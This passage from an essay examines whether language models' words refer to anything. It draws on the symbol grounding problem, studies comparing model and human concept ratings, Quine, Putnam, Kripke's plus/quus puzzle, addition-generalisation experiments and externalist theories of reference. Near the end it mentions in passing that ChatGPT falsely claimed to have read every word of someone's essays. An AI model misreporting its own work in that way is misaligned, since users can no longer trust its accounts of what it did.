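Sighted people have no advantage over blind people with some words. Nobody has seen a prime number. Pebbles can help a child approach the idea, because twelve pebbles can form a rectangle and seven can only form a single line, but the pebbles aren't the number. Physicists have never isolated a quark, and infer quarks from the way particles scatter and from the debris of collisions. Most people who use the word "quark" know it only from hearing or reading it. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (Rhee, 2026) gives the examples of Napoleon and black holes.

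These cases refute the claim that every word a speaker uses meaningfully must refer to something the speaker has perceived. If that were true, schoolteachers would mean nothing when they mention Napoleon, and nobody believes that. The cases don't refute the weaker claim that some words must be tied to perception. Harnad can say that "quark" can be traced through "particle", "smaller" and "part" to things people have handled, and that "prime number" can be traced to the pebbles in the same way.

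### What models recover from text

Researchers can ask language models some of the same questions, and the results look a little like those for blind people. In *Large Language Models Without Grounding Recover Non-Sensorimotor but Not Sensorimotor Features of Human Concepts* (2025), Qihui Xu and colleagues had models rate about 4,400 words that thousands of people had already rated, for instance for how pleasant the thing is, how strongly people experience it by smell, or how much it involves the feet. The models' ratings were most like people's on features that have little to do with the senses, such as emotional tone. They were less like people's on sensory features and least like them on features related to moving the body.

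Models that had also trained on images came closer to people on features connected with sight. Those models differed from the text-only ones in other ways too, so images may not account for the whole gain. But the gain was concentrated in the visual features, which suggests that the images helped. In the earlier *Large Language Models Predict Human Sensory Judgments Across Six Modalities* (2024), Raja Marjieh and colleagues had GPT models judge how similar pairs of colours, sounds and tastes are. The models' judgements correlated with people's in every case and reproduced the colour wheel, but GPT-4, which had trained on images, didn't do better on vision in particular. The two studies tested different abilities, and a model can learn from text alone that red is close to orange and still judge poorly how much people use their hands with a kettle.

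Changde Du and colleagues (2025) gave a text model and a model that also takes images an odd-one-out task like the one Kim's participants did with animal shapes. They collected 4.7 million judgements covering 1,854 kinds of object. For both models, the objects fell into groups much like the ones people make.

These studies measure how closely models resemble people, not whether the models' words mean anything. The human ratings are averages over mostly sighted people, so the blind participants in the animal study would also score low on colour. If their word "flamingo" still refers to flamingos, a model's low score for smell can't by itself show that its word "rose" refers to nothing. A high score wouldn't show that it refers to roses, since a table of the average ratings would also score perfectly.

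### Where the comparison with blind speakers stops

Harnad rejects the comparison between a language model and a blind person. He grants that blind people learn about the visual world from what sighted people tell them, but argues that they can understand it only because enough of their words rest on their own experience. He mentions Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing before she was two. She learned what "water" meant when her teacher spelled the word into one of her hands while water ran over the other. A blind child also moves about and bumps into things, and people around her notice when she gets a word wrong, whereas a model in pretraining has only the finished text.

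The some-words claim relies on this difference, which is real. It excludes a model trained only on text but doesn't exclude any human speaker, so the overgeneralisation objection doesn't work against it. But human cases can't confirm the claim, because nobody has ever learned a language with no senses at all.

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?* (2023), the philosopher David Chalmers argues that a "pure thinker", a being that can think but has never been able to sense anything, is possible in principle. Mathematics is the natural example, because working out whether 91 is prime doesn't seem to require having seen anything. Chalmers also thinks there are significant limits to what such a being could think about. He concludes that language models' lack of senses isn't enough to show that they don't think or understand, though he doesn't conclude that they do. Whether a pure thinker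 is really possible is hard to settle, since the only evidence is what people find conceivable. The limits matter here because a being that could do arithmetic without senses might still be unable to think about a place like Madrid.

Harnad argues that some words must be connected to things by something other than words, because definitions can't go on for ever. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the connection must come through the senses of the system that produces the words. His demand also concerns what words mean *to* whoever uses them. In his view, a chatbot's words mean nothing to the chatbot, but they do mean something to its readers, whose own words are connected to things in the right way. So even if he is right, the sentence "Madrid is the capital of Spain" might have its usual meaning when a chatbot produces it.

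### The vector grounding problem

Language models compute with vectors instead of the rule-governed symbols that Harnad had in mind. This makes little difference to his worry, since a long list of numbers is no more obviously about dogs than the letters "dog" are. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Coelho Mollo and Millière asked how such vectors could be about anything outside language without a human to interpret them. In the final version (2026), they argue that meeting two conditions is enough for this, and that language models can meet both without images or a body.

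They begin by separating five things that people call grounding.

| Kind of grounding | What it connects | Example with "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | a word or internal state with the thing itself | dogs |
| Sensorimotor | a word with sensory or motor representations in the same system | a mental image of a dog |
| Relational | a word with other words | "pet", "furry" |
| Communicative | one speaker's use of a word with another's | two people making sure they mean the same by "dog" |
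| Epistemic | a word with stored information | an entry about dogs in a database |

They argue that only referential grounding solves the problem, because the other kinds connect representations to more representations. This also counts against Harnad's own solution. A mental image of a dog may be richer than the word, but something still has to make it an image of dogs. If it is an image of dogs because dogs caused it, the question becomes whether text can provide the same sort of causal connection. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, agrees that referential grounding is the right notion but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

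Coelho Mollo and Millière take their two conditions from philosophical theories of how brain states represent things. First, the state must carry information about the thing, as smoke carries information about fire. This isn't enough, since smoke doesn't represent fire and can't be mistaken about it. Second, the state must have the *function* of carrying that information. It gets this function from its history. Hearts have the function of pumping blood because that is why they persisted, and certain cells in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges because that is why evolution kept them. If such a cell fires when there is no edge, as happens with some optical illusions, it misrepresents what is there.

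Carrying information is the easier condition for models to meet. People who live in the world write the text that models are trained on, so the text carries information about the world, and models acquire some of it in training. The link is indirect, but so is most people's link to enriched uranium, and their statements about uranium are still about uranium. On the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière concede that a substantial difference remains, because people depend on such indirect links for part of what they know, while language models depend on them for everything.

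Function is harder to establish, because a model's immediate task in pretraining is to predict tokens, and success at that depends only on text. Their main argument therefore concerns the later training on human ratings. If raters prefer accurate answers, success depends on facts about the world. Training then preserves an internal state that helps produce "Madrid is the capital of Spain" partly because the state carries information about Spain, so carrying that information becomes the state's function. They argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes have the same effect in narrow domains with strict rules, such as the game of Othello, where Othello-GPT tracks the board.

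The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objected that it would be odd if fairly minor adjustments at the end of training gave models meaning they otherwise lacked, since those adjustments aren't what makes the models impressive. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply, correctly, that being impressive and being meaningful are separate matters, and that plenty of simple animals have internal states that represent things. A more serious difficulty is that raters reward what they believe to be accurate. Where a mistake is widespread, training will reward it, and the model's surviving internal states may have the function of tracking raters' opinions about Spain rather than Spain itself. A child who learns geography from a teacher is in a similar position, though she can also visit Spain. Automatic checks weaken the objection for computer code, because whether a program passes a test doesn't depend on what anyone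 believes.

It is also hard to show why training kept a given state. Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, tested a set of word vectors and a program in a simple grid world. In both, they found evidence that a particular mechanism contributes to present success, but not that this contribution is why the mechanism survived. The function condition requires evidence of the second kind.

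The theory has an odd consequence, which its defenders accept. If an untrained model started out, by chance, with exactly the same numbers as a trained one, the two would produce the same sentences with the same probabilities, but the untrained model would represent nothing because it has no history. Philosophers have long argued over the equivalent human case, in which lightning strikes a swamp and produces a perfect duplicate of a person. Coelho Mollo and Millière conclude that the duplicate would represent nothing either, so they at least hold people and machines to the same standard.

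On this account, adding a camera or a robot arm to a model doesn't automatically help. CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, connects words to images, but its training rewards only the matching. Having a robot carry out a language model's commands doesn't give the model a new connection to the world either. The situation is different when a single training process covers seeing, acting and succeeding. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to recent robot models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, some of whose internal states survive training because they help the robot produce the right result. These systems come closest to what Harnad asked for, although he required a robot that could pass for a person over a lifetime.

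Other writers accept the indirect link but draw a weaker conclusion from it. Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) argue in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that language models get round the grounding problem, without solving it, by using content that people have already connected to the world. Rhee allows them at most derivative reference, inherited from human practice. Much of this disagreement is about whether second-hand reference is real reference, and it is the only kind most people have for enriched uranium. Coelho Mollo and Millière worry more about what the content might be. A model could track features of the world that help it predict text or earn rewards, and those features needn't match the ones people have words for.

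## Whether anything settles what a word refers to

A critic can take Coelho Mollo and Millière's worry much further by returning to the argument that a model's symbols are open to endless interpretations. Hattiangadi and Schoubye use a version of this argument when they discuss intention, but philosophers developed it to apply to people, long before there were language models.

### Quine's rabbit

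The best-known case comes from *Word and Object* (1960), by the philosopher W. V. Quine. A linguist tries to translate the language of people no outsider has ever talked to. A rabbit runs past, and one of them says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit" and tries the word out when other rabbits appear, and the speakers nod each time. But wherever there is a rabbit there are also undetached parts of a rabbit, so the speakers would nod on the same occasions if "gavagai" applied to those parts. Pointing doesn't help, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at parts of it.

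The linguist could point to the ears, then to the tail, and ask whether this is the same gavagai as that, but a yes would not show that the word refers to whole rabbits rather than rabbit parts. The linguist must first have decided which local word means "same", and if that word really means "part of the same animal as", the answer is also yes for rabbit parts. A translator can make up for an odd choice in one place with another elsewhere, and the translations will still fit everything the speakers do.

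Quine found a less exotic example in Japanese. The phrase for "five oxen" consists of a numeral, a noun and a classifier, a small word that Japanese speakers use when they count animals. One grammarian can attach the classifier to the numeral, so that the noun refers to individual oxen. Another can attach it to the noun, which then works like "cattle", so that the phrase amounts to "five head of cattle". Either way, the English translation is "five oxen". *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) quotes Quine as saying that between the two accounts "there is no question of right and wrong". He thought that people's dispositions to speak settle whatever there is to settle about meaning, and that any question they leave open has no answer. According to Hossein Khani's *Quine and First-Person Authority*, Quine held that the indeterminacy applies not only to foreign languages but also to the words of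 one's neighbours and to one's own.

Unlike the octopus, the linguist can see what the speakers see and ask them questions, so she can rule out many translations of "gavagai", such as "coconut", that the octopus could not. But if Quine is right, several translations still fit, and a critic who says that a model's words refer to nothing because several interpretations fit them has to say the same about "gavagai".

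### Putnam's rearrangement

Hilary Putnam's *Reason, Truth and History* (1981) gives a method for constructing rival interpretations of a language. Suppose there are only three objects, the cities of Madrid, Seville and Lisbon, each with its usual name, and only two predicates, "is a capital" and "is in Spain". A rival interpretation replaces Madrid with Seville, Seville with Lisbon and Lisbon with Madrid. Each name then refers to the replacement for its usual city, and each predicate applies to the replacements for the cities it usually applies to.

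| Expression | Usual interpretation | Rearranged interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Madrid" | Madrid | Seville |
| "Seville" | Seville | Lisbon |
| "Lisbon" | Lisbon | Madrid |
| "is a capital" | applies to Madrid and Lisbon | applies to Seville and Madrid |
| "is in Spain" | applies to Madrid and Seville | applies to Seville and Lisbon |

On the usual interpretation, "Madrid is a capital" is true because "is a capital" applies to Madrid. On the rearranged one, "Madrid" stands for Seville and "is a capital" now applies to Seville, so the sentence is still true. "Lisbon is in Spain" is false on both interpretations, because on the rearranged one "Lisbon" stands for Madrid and "is in Spain" no longer applies to Madrid. The other four simple sentences also keep their truth values, and so do more complicated ones. For example, "Some capital is not in Spain" is true because of Lisbon on the first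 interpretation and because of Madrid on the second.

Rearranging which objects the names refer to leaves the same sentences true, because the predicates are reinterpreted to match and the two changes cancel out. This holds for any number of objects and any vocabulary, so adding more true sentences doesn't rule out the rival interpretations. There are five such rearrangements for three cities and 3,628,799 for ten.

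Putnam allowed for the fact that people look at things as well as using sentences. Azzouni notes in *Putnam's Version* that Putnam always began with "operational" as well as "theoretical" constraints on reference. Theoretical constraints fix which sentences have to come out true. Operational constraints tie sentences to experience, for instance by requiring speakers to accept "There's a cat" when they have certain visual experiences. But an operational constraint of this kind still only determines which sentences people accept and when, and rearranging what the words refer to doesn't change that. Putnam also built a version in which "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation, although "cat" refers to cherries in the actual world.

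The philosopher Tim Button explains in PhilPapers' *The Model-Theoretic Argument* that Putnam was attacking metaphysical realism, roughly the view that words correspond to a world that is what it is whatever anyone thinks. Putnam wanted to show that this view leads to the absurd result that "cat" might refer to cherries. He didn't accept that result himself, but his argument was still about everyone who uses words.

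### Plus and quus

Quine and Putnam left some room for the reply that they had simply ignored the speaker's mind. The philosopher Saul Kripke closed it off in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), with an argument he drew from Ludwig Wittgenstein's later writings. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. Someone asks her for 68 + 57, and she answers 125. A sceptic tells her that the answer should have been 5, because what she has always meant by "plus" is not addition but another function, which Kripke calls quus:

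*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5, otherwise

Kripke agrees that the suggestion is crazy. But if it is false, some fact about her must make it false. The sceptic lets her cite any fact about her behaviour or her mind, and doesn't question her arithmetic or her memory.

Her past sums don't settle whether she meant plus or quus, because every answer she has given is correct for both. When she worked out that 20 + 30 is 50, for example, she also gave the correct answer for 20 quus 30.

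She might say that she learned a general instruction to count out one heap of marbles, count out another, push them together and count the lot. The sceptic answers that by "count" she meant quount. To quount a heap is to count it, unless someone made it by joining two heaps, one of which had 57 marbles or more, in which case the answer is 5. The sceptic can also reinterpret the words of any instruction she adds to explain "count". A mental image doesn't settle what she meant either. If she pictures two small heaps of marbles sliding together, the picture fits both functions, since they give the same answers for small heaps, and it doesn't show how to go on to larger ones.

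Perhaps what she means depends on what she is disposed to answer. She would have said 125 if anyone had asked her earlier, so she meant plus. Many philosophers find this the most promising answer, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) sets out three problems with it.

Her dispositions are finite. Even at one sum a second, day and night for 80 years, she would do only about 2.5 billion, and some numbers are too long for her to read in her lifetime. The sceptic can therefore replace quus with a function that matches addition for every pair of numbers she could ever handle and gives 5 for all other pairs. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* calls this function skaddition. Her dispositions fit skaddition as well as they fit addition.

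People are also disposed to make mistakes. Somebody who regularly forgets to carry will answer 28 when asked for 19 + 19. If he means whatever he is disposed to say, then 28 is the correct answer to the question as he understands it, and he never makes a mistake.

Kripke thought the deepest problem was that a disposition determines only what somebody *will* say, whereas meaning plus by "plus" determines what she *should* say. Philosophers have disputed the claim about meaning ever since, and several deny that meaning alone determines what anyone ought to do. The other two problems don't depend on that claim.

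Kripke also considered calculating machines. The woman might build one and say that she means whatever function it computes. But a real calculator has finitely many parts and can break down, and whether an output of 5 is a fault or the right answer depends on what its designer meant it to compute. The sceptic can then ask what makes it true that the designer meant one function and not another. Nobody chose a function for a language model's "plus", so someone defending meaning in language models can't even appeal to a designer's intention.

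Otherwise the model and the woman are in the same position. Finitely many examples of "plus" shaped both, and both can give only finitely many answers. The philosopher Paul Boghossian, whom the Stanford entry quotes, observed that arguments like Kripke's depend on what content is like, not on what kind of thing has it, so they apply to anything that supposedly has content. They also apply to words outside arithmetic, such as "green", which could mean green until 2100 and blue afterwards.

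### The replies, and whom they help

John Searle, best known for arguing that computers don't understand language, argued in *Indeterminacy, Empiricism, and the First Person* (1987) that a speaker who says "rabbit" knows she means a rabbit and not an undetached rabbit part. Quine assumed that only outward behaviour counts as evidence about meaning. If it follows that there is no difference between meaning rabbits and meaning rabbit parts, Searle says, the assumption is false, because it leaves out the speaker's own point of view.

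This reply is strong against Quine but weaker against Kripke, whose sceptic already lets the speaker look inside herself. She may have a special feeling when she says "plus", but the feeling doesn't contain an answer to 68 + 57. The sentence "By 'Madrid' I mean Madrid" doesn't settle anything either, since it stays true under Putnam's rearrangement, and a chatbot will produce it too. If awareness of one's own meaning fixes reference, the reply works for people but not for any machine that isn't aware of anything. But a speaker can be aware that she means rabbits only if she does mean rabbits, and the sceptic asked what meaning rabbits consists in.

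David Lewis looked outside the speaker for what settles reference. In *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983), he argued that some properties are more natural than others, meaning that things which share them really are alike. Green things resemble one another in a way that things which are "green until 2100 and blue afterwards" do not. On his view, when two interpretations fit a speaker's use equally well, the one that assigns more natural properties is correct. Addition is therefore a better interpretation than quaddition, whose definition needs an extra "otherwise" clause.

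In the example of the three cities, suppose that being a capital and being in Spain are natural enough for the two predicates to keep their usual meanings. Then the sentences also settle what the names refer to. "Madrid is a capital" and "Madrid is in Spain" are both true only if "Madrid" stands for Madrid, the one city of the three that is both. Likewise, "Seville" must stand for Seville, the only one in Spain that isn't a capital, and "Lisbon" for Lisbon, the only capital outside Spain.

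Lewis's reply doesn't depend on senses, consciousness or a body, so it helps a language model as much as a person. It may even help the model more, since it shows how a pattern of sentences could be enough to settle what a word refers to. But naturalness can't rule out a uniform shift of colour words, because the colours a quarter of the way round the colour circle are just as natural as the usual ones. To rule that out, a model needs other sentences, such as ones that connect "red" with blood and "green" with grass.

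Boghossian objected that he could see no sense of "natural" that covers both properties like green and mathematical functions like addition. Others complain that a speaker knows what she means by "plus" without first finding out which functions are natural. Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Lewis on magnetism*, doubts that Lewis ever accepted the view as his own theory of meaning. The reply also depends on nature really being divided up in this way, which many philosophers deny. Putnam argued that it doesn't help to say that causes connect "cat" with cats, because the word "cause" is as open to reinterpretation as any other. Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that this misses the point, because the proposal is that the causes themselves connect the word to cats, whatever anybody's sentences about causes mean. That seems right, and it allows causal theories, on which a word's history settles its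 reference, to answer the rearrangement argument for people and perhaps for machines.

Those who think dispositions settle what a word refers to usually appeal to ideal conditions. The philosopher Simon Blackburn argued that a glass is disposed to break on the planets of Alpha Centauri, even though it would decay before anyone could get it there. In the same way, a person may be disposed to add numbers too long for her to read in her lifetime. Boghossian replied that an ordinary glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, whereas a person who could add numbers of any length would need something like a brain the size of the universe. With that brain she would also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody thinks this shows that she has the potential to be world champion.

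Jared Warren (2020) proposed a more modest version, in which a speaker means plus if she reliably gives the sum when she is sober, rested and clear-headed. This may explain why a drunken mistake doesn't change what she means. The Stanford entry objects that a clear-headed person might mean some quus-like function and reliably give wrong answers, and that the only way to exclude this is to stipulate that she means plus.

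Any success these proposals have with people carries over to models. A model's dispositions are in some ways easier to state, because its parameters fix a probability for every possible next token after any text it can take in. But it can take in only a limited amount of text, so the finitude problem returns. The proposals also need to specify which conditions are normal for a model without mentioning what it means, and nobody has done this for models or for people.

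Another response is to treat the fact that someone means plus as basic, so that it doesn't consist in facts about behaviour, feelings or the brain. Kripke called this idea desperate because it leaves it a mystery how a finite mind could be in a state that fixes the right answer to infinitely many sums. His critics reply that the idea could be true even if this remains a mystery, and that the sceptic just assumed that meaning must consist in something else. In *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989), Boghossian was sympathetic to this view of thoughts but found it implausible for words.

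If meaning isn't made of anything simpler, human speakers escape the argument, but a critic of machine meaning has very little basis for an objection, because nobody can inspect a model's construction and show that the ingredients are missing. Some defenders of this view add a requirement. Claudine Verheggen, building on the philosopher Donald Davidson, argues that nobody can have a language without having interacted with another speaker about things in a shared world, since that is how people become aware that they can be wrong. Every ordinary speaker meets this requirement and a model fresh from pretraining doesn't, so it might mark a real difference. But the requirement rests on her account of how people come to grasp that they can be wrong, not on the number of interpretations that fit a text.

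Kripke, on Wittgenstein's behalf, accepts the sceptic's conclusion that no fact makes it true that Jones means addition by "+", but tries to show that this is harmless. Other people may still properly say that Jones means addition when his answers agree with theirs often enough and his mistakes aren't bizarre, as answering 5 to 68 + 57 would be. The practice is useful because, for example, a customer who hands over a slip marked "five red apples" needs a grocer who uses "five" in the same way.

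Blackburn pointed out that a community has the same problem as an individual, because its members' dispositions are finite too, and they might all be skadding together. Kripke could answer that he wasn't claiming that a fact about the community constitutes meaning. But then his conditions concern only answers and agreement, and a chatbot that handles the grocer's slip correctly meets them as well as a new shop assistant does. A human who had lived alone from birth would meet them less well, since nobody would be there to agree or disagree with him. Kripke allowed that others can take such a person into their community by judging him by their own standards, and people could decide to do the same for a chatbot. Whether they should depends on what membership of a community requires.

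### The ambiguity barrier

In *Large Language Models Understanding* (2025), Daniel Nissani revived the argument from many interpretations as a "semi-formal proof" that language models understand nothing. The argument, in outline, is as follows.

1. A community has a set of concepts, *K*, and the same number of words, *W*. Its language, *L*, pairs each concept with one word.
2. The way its members talk gives every word a probability of coming next in every context. Call the table of these probabilities *P*.
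3. A second community, in a very different world, could have equally many concepts, none of them shared with the first, and its table of probabilities could happen to be practically the same as *P*.
4. Which sounds or marks serve as words is a matter of convention, so the second community could use the same ones.
5. A language model learns only *W* and *P*. It therefore can't tell whether a word expresses a concept from the first community or one from the second.
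6. So the model's words are detached from all concepts, and it doesn't understand them.

Nissani's pairs of communities include Inuit in Alaska and Waorani in the Amazon, and humans and intelligent ants. If an ant and a human read the same chatbot's output, each would understand it in terms of their own concepts. He says a human learner doesn't have this problem because she learns *K* and *L* along with *W* and *P*.

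The argument depends most on its third step, which Nissani supports with the principle that whatever exists is possible. Since one set of that many concepts exists, the principle shows that such a set is possible, but not that a second set with nothing in common with the first could give rise to the same table. The table for English covers arithmetic textbooks and legal contracts as well as small talk about rabbits, and it is hard to see how people whose texts had exactly that pattern could have no concept of two or of negation.

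Putnam's rearrangement would give Nissani a similar result more cheaply, without a second community. But then it applies to everyone.

The fifth step is about what the model can tell, but his conclusion is about what its words are connected to. Kripke's sceptic kept these questions apart by granting the speaker perfect knowledge of herself. A model's training text came from one of the two communities, and that history might settle whose words the model is using even if the model cannot find out which community it was.

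The proof can also be applied to a child. *W* and *P* are replaced by everything that ever reaches her, including the words she hears and all the signals from her eyes, ears and skin. Another world, full of quite different things, could send her the same signals in the same order. That is wildly improbable, but Nissani's second community is no more probable, and his proof requires only possibility, "no matter how small the probability might be". The child cannot tell from anything she has received which world she is in. By Nissani's fifth and sixth steps, her words are therefore detached from all concepts and she understands nothing.

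Nissani would answer that she has the concepts in *K*. But he defines *K* to include the relations between the concepts and the physical world, so he has given the child by definition the connection that the model is supposed to lack. He does cite evidence that people have a store of concepts. Researchers who recorded from single cells in human brains found some that respond selectively to one person or thing, such as the actress Jennifer Aniston, whether the patient sees a picture or reads a name. But a cell that fires whenever Aniston appears also fires whenever undetached parts of Aniston appear, so Quine's question arises again about the cell. Nissani says without argument that current models evidently have nothing comparable, but Othello-GPT's record of the board is at least a modest counterexample.

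A sighted child still has more evidence than a learner with only text, so she has fewer rival interpretations to exclude. She can check that nobody has shifted the colour words round the colour circle, while the text-only learner has to work it out from sentences about blood and grass. This difference counts against models trained on text alone, and less against models also trained on pictures, which Nissani's proof doesn't cover.

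### Testing models on addition

Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) return to Kripke's example in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*. They treat language models as a working version of the idea that a word's meaning is its use, since a model learns only from patterns of use. They argue that a finite record of use can't determine how to apply a word in new cases. So a high score on a finite set of test questions doesn't show that a model has learned a rule.

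They then trained several small models to add numbers up to a certain length and tested them on longer ones. A version of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, trained on numbers of up to 15 digits, got 94 per cent of sums right within that range, 0.1 per cent with 16 or 17 digits, and none with 18 or 19. Giving models help with the structure of numbers let them add somewhat longer numbers, but accuracy still fell sharply as length increased. A small Qwen model trained on up to 20 digits went from no correct answers on slightly longer sums to 73 per cent when the input marked which digits belonged in the same column, but got only 34 per cent with 23 or 24 digits.

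In another test, the researchers gave larger models a step-by-step rule for adding two numbers and asked them to write out every step. The best, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, got 90 out of 100 sums right with five-digit numbers and 39 with 35-digit numbers. Only 24 of the 90 correct five-digit sums came with a correct sequence of steps.

A child who has learned column addition on 15-digit numbers can do a 17-digit sum, perhaps with a few more slips, so the first experiment is good evidence that those small models hadn't learned to add the way the child has. But Barman and colleagues are wrong to describe the collapse as what the plus/quus problem predicts. Kripke's sceptic doesn't predict that anybody will get sums wrong. The woman in his story answers 125, and he would press the same question even if she gave the right answer all her life, because her record would fit skaddition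 as well as addition. A model's early failure shows only that it is bad at long sums, and the sceptic could ask the same question about a model that never failed.

The proposed remedy faces the same sceptical objection. On this proposal, people get beyond finite experience through abstraction, which replaces particular numbers with variables, and recursion, which applies the same step again and again without limit. These abilities are probably important, and it is sensible to test for them. But a child also learns to "repeat until no digits are left" from finitely many lessons, and the sceptic can say she learned to repeat until no digits are left or until the millionth step, whichever comes first. If that possibility shows that a model hasn't grasped a rule, it also shows that the child hasn't.

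Barman and colleagues identify one difference that this reply doesn't answer. A community keeps correcting its speakers, whereas a model under test is checked against a fixed list of prewritten answers. The difference is smaller for chatbots in use, since users correct them mid-conversation and developers can train later versions on the results. The experiments used small or medium-sized models whose parameters anyone can download, not the leading systems of late 2026. The researchers also acknowledge that tools may help models add longer numbers.

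### If nobody's words mean anything

One could accept all these arguments and apply them to everyone. In a mild version of this view, reference is partly indeterminate, as Quine thought, but people can go on using language as before. Under Putnam's rearrangement, "Lisbon is in Spain" is still false, whichever city "Lisbon" stands for. Someone who takes this view can still say that ChatGPT's claim to have read every word of Amanda Guinzburg's essays was false, and that Luke was wrong about Peano. But they can't say that indeterminacy affects only language models.

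The drastic conclusion is that nobody means anything by any word. Kripke called it "insane and intolerable", and also self-defeating, because if it were true, the sceptic's own words would mean nothing and there would be no conclusion to accept. Boghossian's "The Status of Content" (1990) develops the charge of self-defeat more carefully. Suppose every statement of the form "this sentence means such-and-such" is false. A statement can be false only if it has a truth condition, a way the world would have to be for it to be true. But having a truth condition is the core of having a meaning, and on this view no sentence has a meaning. So those statements have no truth conditions and can't be false.

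The denier might say instead that statements about meaning aren't false but do some other job, as "Let's write a fugue!" expresses a plan without stating a fact. The Stanford entry explains that this doesn't obviously help, because even "Let's write a fugue!" has correct and incorrect uses. A sceptic can ask what makes it a proposal to write a fugue and not a proposal to write a fugue before some date and a novel after it. So the denier still seems to need some fact that settles which job a sentence does.

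Michael Devitt believes that words have meanings, but he thinks Boghossian's way of defending them begs the question. Devitt (1990), in *Transcendentalism about Content*, compares it with a cruder argument, which says that a woman who claims "There are no beliefs" must believe that there are none, and so contradicts herself. That argument assumes that she has beliefs, which is what she denies. Similarly, someone who denies that sentences have truth conditions won't call the sentences she opposes false. She will need another word for what is wrong with them, perhaps one that means that the evidence counts against them. She can also keep talking, since people could talk without any correct theory of what they were doing. As Devitt writes, "Talking is one thing, the folk theory of talking another". Barrio (1996), in *Trascendentalismo, contenido semático y verdad*, also rejects the charge of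 incoherence, because someone can go on calling sentences true while denying that they have contents.

Devitt seems right that nobody has shown that people who deny meaning contradict themselves on terms they must accept. But he thinks they need a very strong argument against ordinary talk of meaning, which is used in the sciences as well as daily life, and a replacement for it that can explain why people say what they say and how others manage to act on it. He thinks no one has come close to providing either. Kripke's argument might be a strong enough argument, but people who ask for five apples mostly get five, and that is stronger evidence for meaning than a puzzle about which fact makes "plus" mean plus is against it.

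The drastic conclusion doesn't help anyone who wants to show that machine text is meaningless. It would make the chatbot's sentence about Madrid meaningless, but also every sentence that critics write about chatbots, so there would be no contrast between them. Devitt adds that a plausible replacement theory would still have to distinguish genuine utterances from gibberish in its own terms. The new theory would have to explain the picnic case again, and it might not group the chatbot with the ants.

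## Reference through a word's history and through deference

If causes connect the word "cat" to cats, as Lewis supposed, they may bypass the speaker's mind. Externalism is the view that what a word refers to depends partly on facts outside the speaker's head, such as where the word came from and how other people use it. Philosophers developed it in the 1970s mainly to explain human speech, but such facts might also hold for a machine's words, even if the machine has nothing like a human mind.

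### Physicists, trees and diseases

On an older theory, a name refers to whatever fits the information that speakers associate with it. "Richard Feynman" would refer to Feynman because speakers know things that are true only of him. In *Naming and Necessity* (1980), Saul Kripke objected that many people know only that Feynman was a famous physicist. That was also true of Murray Gell-Mann, and these people couldn't say how the two men differed. Yet when they ask whether Feynman is still alive, they are asking about Feynman.

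Kripke proposed that a chain of communication connects a speaker's use of a name to what the name refers to. Parents name a baby, their friends pick up the name, and it spreads from speaker to speaker. A later speaker who uses the name refers to that person, even if she has forgotten where she heard it. Whoever introduces a name fixes what it refers to, either by naming a thing that is present or by describing it.

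Hilary Putnam argued for a similar view of words for kinds of thing in *The Meaning of 'Meaning'* (1975). He imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its rivers is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes the same as H2O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, an English speaker and her double on Twin Earth could have had the same beliefs about what each called "water", but her word referred to H2O and her double's to XYZ. Mandelkern and Linzen point out that a speaker from Earth could truly say that there is no water on Twin Earth. When chemists found out that water was H2O, they learned something about water without changing what the word meant.

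Putnam also said that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech. If someone like him points at an elm and says "That's a beech", he is wrong, so his word "beech" refers to beeches even though nothing he knows distinguishes them from elms. Putnam's explanation was that ordinary speakers rely on experts. Deference is using a word to refer to whatever other speakers, or experts, refer to with it.

Tyler Burge, in *Individualism and the Mental* (1979), described a patient who has had arthritis in his wrists and ankles for years and tells his doctor that it has spread to his thigh. Arthritis is an inflammation of the joints, so nobody can have it in the thigh. When the doctor explains this, the patient accepts the correction instead of protesting that he was using "arthritis" for something else. So he was talking about arthritis all along, and said something false about it. Burge then imagined a community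 in which doctors also use "arthritis" for certain ailments of the thigh. A man with the same body and private history could say the same words there and be right.

The patient's case goes further than Putnam's trees, because he has misunderstood the word itself and still refers to what his doctor refers to. People constantly refer to medicines, court orders and engine parts that they couldn't identify. A child who asks who Napoleon was is asking about Napoleon, even though she doesn't know who he was. Bender and Koller's octopus couldn't find the coconut in a row of objects, but Putnam couldn't tell elms from beeches either, so the octopus's failure doesn't show that "coconut" in its messages referred to nothing.

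Externalists do expect speakers to know something. Putnam, for example, thought a competent speaker must know a stereotype, such as that an elm is a kind of tree. This condition doesn't exclude language models, because connections between words are what they learn best, and a toddler who has just learned the word "elm" may meet it less well.

### What Luke's mistake shows

Mandelkern and Linzen apply this to models through Luke, the logic student who texted that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. They suppose that he had never heard of Peano until he read an article consisting of one sentence, "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete". His only substantial belief about Peano is therefore false, and it fits Kurt Gödel and nobody else. If "Peano" in Luke's message referred to whoever fitted his beliefs, it would refer to Gödel and the message would be true. But the message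 is false. The argument continues from there:

1. Luke's "Peano" refers to Peano.
2. Luke has never encountered Peano, couldn't tell him from Gödel, and has no substantial true belief about him.
3. So referring to somebody doesn't require any of these things.
4. What connects Luke's word to Peano is its history, which runs back through the article and earlier uses to the man himself.
5. A language model that trained on the same article got the name from the same history.
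6. So if the model's use of "Peano" continues that history in the right way, it refers to Peano.

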